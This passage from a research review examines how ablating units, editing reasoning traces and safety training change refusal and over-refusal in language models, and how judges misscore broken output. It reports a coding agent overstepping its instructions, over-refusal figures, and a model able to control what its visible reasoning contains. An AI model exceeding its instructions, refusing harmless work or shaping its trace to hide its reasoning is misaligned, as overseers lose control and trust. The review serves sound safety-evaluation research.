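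A second measure took severity into account from the start. Among lesions of similar severity, damage to reading and damage to writing tended to rise together, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.48. But both scores included the same number, the log-probability of the correct text:

reading = log-probability of the correct text − log-probability of the alternative,

writing = log-probability of the correct text − log-probability of the model's favourite continuation.

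Anything that lowers the shared term lowers both scores. Changes in that term alone explained 57% of the variation in reading damage and 96% of the variation in writing damage. Removing it algebraically cut the correlation between the scores to 0.13, and removing it by regression left no detectable correlation. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew this measure as well. Equal severity is therefore not enough if the two scores share a term.

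Refusals can also affect both reasoning and safety scores, because "I cannot help with that" counts as a wrong answer to a maths problem and a safe answer to a harmful request. Any damage that makes a model give this reply more often will lower its reasoning score and raise its safety score. The two abilities will then seem to compete, even if they are otherwise unrelated. This could explain some of the trade-off that Li and colleagues found between safety prompts and mathematics, if the prompts led the models to refuse some of the problems.

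Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, show that matching lesions by severity is practical. They paired lesions of feed-forward blocks with lesions of attention in the same layer whose KL divergence was typically within 5%. The two kinds of lesion still produced different symptoms, with a median distance of 28 percentage points between their symptom profiles. Each profile came from only 20 prompts, so some of that distance is due to chance.

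In a refusal experiment, researchers could adjust the number of disabled units until the reasoning ablation and the safety ablation change the model's predictions on neutral text, such as recipes, by the same amount. Harmful requests would be a poor choice for this matching, because any change in refusal would count towards the measured severity of the ablation.

### What damaged models write

Roll and colleagues adapted a clinical test for aphasia, a loss of language ability caused by brain damage, to language models. In five models with about a billion parameters, they set between 25 and 100% of the weights in a single matrix of a single layer to zero. A Gemini model then labelled the symptoms in each of 112,426 answers, and well over half had at least one. Damage to feed-forward blocks in particular made the text vaguer, shorter, more formulaic or more likely to go off topic.

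The researchers asked the models to describe a scene in which a boy is pushing a girl. One damaged model wrote, "The girl is the girl. She has a thing." Another wrote little except the word "the". A third described the scene and then added, "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request", although the request was harmless.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found similar changes after damaging only 2% of a model's units. They chose units linked to particular types of aphasia and compared the results with those of random lesions of the same size. They tried both silencing the units and overwriting their weights with random numbers. When asked how it was today, one damaged model answered "Yes" and another replied, "You are not an AI model." Models with random damage still gave sensible answers. A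 safety study that compares targeted with random damage may therefore be comparing broken text with fluent text, and the safety scores alone would not reveal this.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Hu and colleagues' models. Roll and colleagues found that early layers, which Hu and colleagues damaged, were the most vulnerable. But training models to follow instructions reduced the number of symptoms by 81%, and damaging any single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model caused no detectable symptoms. Hu and colleagues' ablation was sparser but covered 11 layers. A few sample answers from their damaged models would help to show whether they had similar symptoms.

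### Scoring broken text

If a damaged model answers a request for bomb-making instructions with only "Yes", it has neither refused nor given any help. Many safety judges would count this as safe. For example, the judge in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) is instructed to label an answer safe if it refuses, warns or provides only "benign or non-actionable information". Gibberish, such as a single word repeated for a page, would also meet that definition. The study avoids this problem by checking separately for gibberish.

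Other judges make the opposite mistake and label broken answers harmful. *Centered Ablation* (2026) gave two safety classifiers 120 broken answers from an ablated version of Gemma-2-9B. Llama Guard 3-8B labelled 98.3% of them harmful, while the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark labelled 1.7% harmful. When given 120 fluent answers, the two classifiers agreed. In the study's main comparison, two ablation methods had attack success rates of 64.8% and 18.4% according to Llama Guard. When the study counted only fluent answers, the rates were 15.8% and 17.3%.

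This is mildly reassuring about Hu and colleagues' result, because they also used Llama Guard 3-8B. If their damaged models had been writing gibberish of this kind, the classifier would probably have labelled much of it harmful, but it rated at least 98% of the replies safe. Li and colleagues also used a version of Llama Guard, so gibberish is a less likely explanation for the safety of their pruned models. But the classifiers' scores for gibberish come from one model with one type of damage, and Llama Guard might treat short or vague text differently.

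A simple filter can remove the worst text before a judge sees it. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) rejects answers that have fewer than 15 characters, have more than 12% of their letters outside the Latin alphabet, or repeat themselves too much. One repetition test requires at least 35% of the words to be distinct in answers of 12 or more words. The paper reports the share of answers that pass the filter with each result. These rules are crude, because they would reject both "Yes" and the curt refusal "No, I can't." but accept the description of the girl who has a thing.

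A judge with more categories can make it obvious when harmful answers fall because gibberish rises. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has separate labels for safe and coherent answers, harmful answers, gibberish, gibberish with harmful elements, and answers that don't explicitly refuse but give no harmful instructions.

Multiple-choice tests are a poor way to check that a model can still write after units are switched off. *Centered Ablation* describes interventions that changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.7 points but altered up to 88% of a model's answers to harmless open-ended questions.

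### When refusing everything looks safe

A model can write well and still get a misleading safety score. Suppose two damaged models each refuse 98% of harmful requests, but one refuses 4% of harmless requests and the other refuses 90%. Their attack success rates may be identical, but only the first model's refusals depend much on whether a request is harmful. The gap between each model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests shows this, at 94 points for the first model and 8 for the second.

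The harmless requests should include some that sound dangerous, because a damaged model might still answer questions about the weather while refusing anything with an alarming word in it. Others should have nothing to do with safety, because the unprompted refusal in Roll and colleagues' scene description suggests that ablation can make a model produce stock refusals in almost any context.

### When only the wording changes

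Liu and colleagues, whose experiment on Qwen3-4B showed how far a count of refusals can mislead, found their 50 neurons by perturbation probing. The method compares a harmful request with a slightly misspelt copy. Swapping two letters in a key word, as in "metahmphetamine", changes how the model cuts the word into tokens, but a person can still read it. Each feed-forward neuron then gets a score:

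score = push towards refusal × change in activation.

The push is how much the neuron's output favours words that open a refusal over words that open a compliant answer. If a neuron has a push of 0.5 and the misspelling lowers its activation from 4 to 1, its score is 0.5 × (1 − 4) = −1.5. The method selects the neurons with scores furthest from zero, and the researchers then switch them off to test whether they affect refusal.

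Almost none of the 520 responses became harmful after the ablation. Of these, 296 changed from a stock refusal to a warning and a discussion of legal consequences, and another 96 became hedged or unclear. A program that searched only for apologies and phrases such as "I'm unable to" would count all 296 warnings as successful attacks. The warnings persisted even when Liu and colleagues disabled 500 neurons, so withholding help did not depend on the neurons that produced the model's usual phrases.

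The first word of an answer can also be misleading. In undamaged models, the gap between the scores for refusal words and compliant words correctly predicted the response to 94 to 100% of harmful prompts. Disabling the 50 neurons greatly reduced this gap, yet the model almost never complied. Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they disabled ten neurons that affect whether a smaller Qwen model contradicts the user. When asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, the model began by agreeing and then explained that the capital is Paris. The gap is still useful for detecting small changes, but researchers also need to read the complete answers.

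An overall average can hide changes in opposite directions. Disabling the same 50 neurons made Qwen3-4B refuse more clearly on 7 of 17 prompts about suicide. Results also varied between models. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling 1,000 neurons turned all 12 tested refusals into apparent compliance, but about half of the resulting text was degraded. In Gemma-2-9B, the method found no neurons whose removal affected refusal.

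### Measures that guard against these errors

| Possible error | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The replacement value puts the network in an abnormal state | Repeat the ablation with mean and resampled values, and vary the dose |
| Other units make up for the loss | Measure the gap between refusing and complying, then look for backups and disable them too |
| One ablation does more damage overall than the other | Match the two by the shift in next-word predictions on neutral text |
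| The reasoning and safety scores share an ingredient | Count refusals and broken answers to reasoning questions separately from wrong answers |
| A judge misclassifies broken text | Filter for fluency, report how many answers fail, and compare two judges |
| Fluent but empty text counts as safe | Ask harmless open-ended questions and score how well the model answers them |
| The model refuses everything | Measure refusals of harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous |
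| Only the wording of refusals changes | Judge the complete answer for harmful content, with a separate label for warnings |

Researchers who saved their ablated models' answers could do several of these checks in an afternoon without a new ablation. They could filter the answers for fluency, run a second judge on them and relabel the refusals.

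## Changing the written reasoning instead of the network

Most of the complications in the ablation studies come from damaging the network. Reasoning models write down much of their reasoning, so researchers can change that text instead. They can delete it, cut it short or add words to it, then count refusals as before. The network stays intact, so there are no missing units for others to compensate for, and the model can still write fluently. Researchers can also retrain a model to reason differently, but this changes the network as well as the text.

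These experiments test whether refusal depends on written reasoning, but they don't change what the model works out in its layers while it reads the request. Suppose a user asks which human foods are toxic to dogs and mentions that the neighbour's dog barks all night. A model might connect the question to the complaint only when it writes "they may want to poison the dog" in its trace. Deleting the trace would then remove the connection. If the model instead makes the connection in its layers, it will still refuse without the trace, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it refused without reasoning.

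A trace is also an imperfect record of the network's internal reasoning. Anthropic says its model Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what its written thinking contains.

### Predicting the decision from the first token

Ri and colleagues studied four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly disguised requests, and 2,885 benign prompts chosen to trigger refusals. These prompts were much harder than the blunt requests in most ablation studies. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, compared with 11.9% of the requests in AdvBench. Four safety classifiers judged each final answer.

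Their first-token probe had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.84 to 0.95, which means that when a request the model later refused was paired with one it answered, the refused request had the higher score in 84 to 95% of pairs. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three requests that the model later refuses, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two that it answers. The refused request has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

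The first word was a poor predictor, so the information was in the model's internal state. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 points along the prompt. The signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, before the model had written anything.

This is good evidence that the network is usually inclined towards one outcome before it writes, but it does not show that the written reasoning has no effect. The probe could be detecting a kind of request that the model's reasoning reliably leads it to refuse. Similarly, a teacher may be able to predict which pupils will solve 17 × 24, but the pupils still have to do the working.

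The internal state at the first token also depends only on the prompt and that one token. A probe there can learn which prompts a model tends to refuse, but it can barely distinguish two traces from the same prompt that end differently, because those differences arise later.

### Cutting the trace short

To see how soon the outcome settles, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut each one at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from each cut and calculated

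continuation variance = average of 4 × q × (1 − q),

where q is the share of the eight answers that were refusals. The 4 makes the largest possible value 1.

| Refusals out of 8 | q | 4 × q × (1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

If every answer were a coin toss, the average would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly. The measured values were below 0.2 after 20% of the trace and then fell further. An average of 0.2 could mean that one cut in five gives an even split and the others are unanimous, so a minority of cases may still be undecided at that point.

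Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking rarely steers the model away from its early course. The formula by itself supports a weaker claim, because it measures whether the eight answers at each cut agree. If the model has to answer immediately after the cut, all eight answers could comply at 20% and all eight could refuse at 80%, and the variance would be zero at both points even though the answer had changed. If the model goes on thinking after the cut, low variance means that the remaining reasoning nearly always leads to the same answer. The model may still need that reasoning, just as the pupils need their working even though it leads to the same answer every time.

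A more direct test is to cut the reasoning off at different points and compare the answers. Ri and colleagues found that more thinking tended to make most of the models comply more with both harmful and benign prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to comply less. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

### When the trace changes its mind

In some traces, the model appears to deliberate. It may write that a request looks dangerous, then that the user is probably a novelist, then that it should be careful anyway. Ri and colleagues had three frontier models label each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15 and 34% of traces, depending on the model, switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance at least once.

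For each switch, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 answers from each point. The refusal rate did not change significantly for 71 to 92% of switches. About three-quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed, so the trace read as undecided when the outcome was nearly certain.

When a switch did have a significant effect, it moved the answers toward the new stance 87 to 98% of the time. This is evidence that a written change of stance can affect these models' answers, although it seldom does.

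### With and without a trace

Removing the whole trace is the closest equivalent to an ablation. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, and recorded the majority decision in each set. The two decisions matched for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

The changes in the other prompts did not make any model better at both answering benign prompts and refusing harmful ones. With thinking on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more, so they refused fewer benign prompts but gave more harmful answers. GPT-OSS-20B refused more benign and harmful prompts. Majority decisions can miss smaller shifts, since a prompt that goes from 17 refusals to 32 counts as unchanged. More sensitive measures gave similar results, though Phi differed slightly.

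Yan and colleagues had already compared the two modes in four Qwen3 models, using harmful requests from HEx-PHI and a mix of easy and very hard mathematics problems.

| Model | Misalignment, thinking off → on | Mathematics accuracy, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.39% → 22.94% | 8.33% → 35.09% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.76% → 15.72% | 15.00% → 43.14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.63% → 23.12% | 11.67% → 42.86% |
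| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.41% → 14.10% | 41.67% → 42.11% |

Every model gave harmful answers more often with thinking on, and the 32B model gave them three times as often. Yan and colleagues found that the traces often dealt with how to carry out the task, such as writing a detailed tutorial, and not with what the tutorial was for. They describe this as a trade-off between reasoning and safety. The model in the last row does not fit that description well, because thinking nearly doubled its misalignment rate but barely improved its mathematics. Writing a trace can apparently weaken safety without making a model much better at solving problems.

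Turning thinking off removes the trace but, in these models, leaves an empty reasoning section in the text. Yan and colleagues found attention heads that attend to this section and support refusal, so turning thinking off also adds a cue that favours refusing. Replacing the trace with neutral text of the same length, such as a description of the weather, would help to separate the effect of losing the trace from the effect of this cue.

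### Adding a few words at the start

If written reasoning had no effect on a model's behaviour, changing how a trace begins would make no difference. Ri and colleagues tested a defence called SafePath, which starts every trace with the words "Let's think about safety first." The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on benign ones. It shows how well a model tells the two apart.

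| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | Gap in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% | 7.1 → 18.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% | 8.2 → 20.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% | 14.2 → −3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% | 28.6 → 28.7 |

Five words at the start of the reasoning trace cut Olmo's harmful answers by more than half. Ri and colleagues emphasise that over-refusal rose in every model, and Phi's refusals increased indiscriminately. But in Qwen and Olmo, refusals of harmful prompts rose more than refusals of benign ones, which widened the gap between the two. The general shift towards refusal may explain part of this, since a model that answers nearly everything cannot show a large gap. Even so, the opening words of a trace clearly influence what these models do.

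Yan and colleagues instead began the traces of eight models with a sentence that committed the models to lazy reasoning, such as looking for simple confirmation without re-examining their logic. Misalignment was about 10 points higher on average than in a control group whose opening sentence discouraged such shortcuts.

The effect of these openings is consistent with the low continuation variance. If an outcome is mostly settled within the first fifth of a trace, the best place to change it is at the start. It is less clear whether the models then reason about safety or merely continue in a cautious tone. SafePath reduced the number of influential changes of stance in every model, which suggests that it makes the models more cautious without making them deliberate more.

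### The drop at the end of the trace

The drop in refusal score that Yin and colleagues found occurs at the other end of the trace, at its closing tokens. Those tokens are the same in every trace, so their wording cannot explain the drop. The researchers reasoned that attention heads must be carrying information from earlier in the text.

When they switched off the heads that lowered the score, they rescaled what remained to its normal size to keep the text coherent. Disabling 3% of heads made harmful answers much rarer, and disabling 10% more than doubled the refusal score. They did not generate answers at the 10% level because disabling so many heads can make the text incoherent. They caution that self-repair limits what ablation can achieve, and that intervening on a head may harm abilities unrelated to safety.

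A high refusal score through the middle of the trace may be compatible with an early decision to comply, because the two studies measured different things. Ri and colleagues compared traces that ended in refusal with traces that ended in compliance, and found that the internal states of the two groups were far apart at the start, close in the middle and far apart at the end. This pattern would be expected if nearly all traces on harmful prompts identify the harm in the middle, and the refusal score drops at the end of only some of them. The state at the first token may already indicate which ones. Both studies included the R1-distilled Llama-8B model, so researchers could check this by running both probes on the same traces.

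### Training on reasoning and on copying

Fine-tuning on mathematics can also weaken safety. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on three sets of mathematics problems. Misalignment rose by an average of about 1 point for two of the sets and about 5 points for GSM8K, whose solutions take several steps. Four of the models accounted for most of the GSM8K increase, and the other four changed by less than 1 point.

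To test whether training on any text about mathematics would cause the increase, Yan and colleagues kept the same questions but trained the models only to copy earlier information from them. Misalignment fell by 0.05 points, whereas it rose by 5.27 points with the reasoning version. The wording of the questions is therefore not enough to explain the loss of safety.

But copying is very easy, so training on it may have hardly changed the models. A stricter control would train them on a harder task that needs no reasoning, such as memorising random strings, until their predictions on neutral text had shifted as far as they did after training on GSM8K.

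Another comparison is better matched. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite long solutions to the GSM8K problems, once to add mental shortcuts and once to remove them. Training on the solutions with shortcuts raised misalignment by about 15 points on average, while training on the careful ones raised it by less than 2 and lowered it in five of the eight models. The solutions were of similar length, so the style of reasoning seems to matter more than the amount. (Mixtral is a striking exception, since even the careful solutions raised its rate by 29 points.)

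### Training models to reason about safety rules

If careless reasoning makes a model less safe, teaching it to reason carefully about harm might help. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the best-known attempt. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then showed the model written safety rules with each request, collected reasoning traces that applied the rules, and removed the rules from the examples. Training on these examples taught the model to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the rules.

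In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a question about payments that the police cannot trace and asks for an answer that does not reveal the decoded text. In its written reasoning, the model decodes the message letter by letter, considers the policy and concludes that the user is trying to trick it. A model probably could not refuse this request for the right reason without decoding the message somewhere.

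OpenAI reported that o1, the resulting model, resisted disguised attacks better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models while refusing fewer harmless requests. Thinking did not produce both improvements in Ri and colleagues' four models. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its use of safety rules, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much the trace contributed. Running o1 with its reasoning cut short would have been more informative.

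Later work on open models has been less encouraging. Ri and colleagues tested six training methods, most of which teach models to write safety reasoning. One of them, ThinkSafe, lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another, STAR-1, raised the attack success rate on GPT-OSS-20B from 26.5% to 71.7%. None of the six methods consistently increased how often a trace changed the outcome. Hu and colleagues also lowered attack rates by training with written rationales, but they did not measure over-refusal.

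*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether such training helps when a model has to infer a harmful request from fragments scattered through a long text. After either of two kinds of training in safety reasoning, an R1-distilled Qwen model responded safely every time when it only had to retrieve an explicit request, but less reliably when it had to infer one. Its refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and to 36.4% with the other.

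Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small chat models on safety reasoning from larger models. They sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. Many prompts that got an unsafe response on a single try got safe responses more than half the time. The unsafe responses usually still contained reasoning, but they left the model's internal state closer to that of the original chat model. Choosing the response furthest from the original model reduced attack success by 28 to 35% on average, while choosing at random made almost no difference.

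For these small models, the outcome often depends on something that happens while the model is writing, not on the prompt alone. This is some evidence against a strong reading of Ri and colleagues' early predictions. An AUROC of 0.9 across thousands of prompts is compatible with many prompts for which either outcome is possible.

### What the newest system cards add

The leading laboratories still present reasoning as a benefit to safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that reasoning helps the models follow its policies and resist attempts to bypass safety rules. Its tests of disallowed content compare GPT-5.6 with earlier models, so they do not show how much of the safety comes from reasoning. The card also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent inside the company, overstepped its instructions more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence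 at the highest reasoning settings is part of the cause. Exceeding instructions is a different failure from answering a harmful request, but in both cases the model puts completing the task ahead of a limit.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the models that way. OpenAI already reports capabilities at several settings, and doing the same for these safety tests would show how safety changes with the amount of written reasoning.

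In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that 96.34% of responses to harmful requests were harmless and that the model refused only 0.09% of benign requests. A model can therefore keep both error rates low, at least on Anthropic's prompts, which may be easier than those of Ri and colleagues. These figures combine runs with thinking on and off. In the consumer app, where thinking is always on, 98.54% of responses to harmful requests were harmless and the model refused 0.47% of benign ones, but the app also gives the model safety instructions. Anthropic has the data to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of the instructions, but readers can't do so from the combined figures.

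### Comparing these results with the ablations

The results of the two kinds of experiment agree best for the R1-distilled models. Li and colleagues made these models safer by removing weights that matter for solving problems, and Yin and colleagues got more refusals by cutting the reasoning traces short. Reasoning at length, or something that comes with it, seems to make these models less likely to refuse. Cutting a trace does not damage the network, so incoherent output from a damaged network cannot explain the extra refusals. This makes the pruning result more believable too.

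The results for Qwen3-8B conflict. When Zhang and colleagues disabled units that supposedly carry the trace's safety reasoning into the answer, harmful answers doubled. If the trace was protecting the model, turning thinking off should have had a similar effect, but when Yan and colleagues did this, misalignment fell from 15.72% to 9.76%. Ri and colleagues also found that thinking made the model comply more.

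Differences between the experiments may account for some of this. Zhang and colleagues' prompts were in several languages, and the empty reasoning section may encourage refusal. But the simplest explanation is that some of the disabled units support refusal directly, in addition to any role in carrying the trace. Zhang and colleagues' swap of traces between languages also suggests this, since it hardly affected how often Qwen gave harmful answers. Disabling the units on the same prompts with thinking off would test this.

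None of these experiments contradicts Hu and colleagues' ablation, because the chat models in that study write no reasoning trace. The early signal Ri and colleagues found suggests that much of a refusal can form while a model is still reading the prompt. This could reflect either a reaction to surface wording or reasoning within the layers. Editing the trace cannot distinguish between the two, so answering Hu and colleagues' question still requires interventions inside the network.
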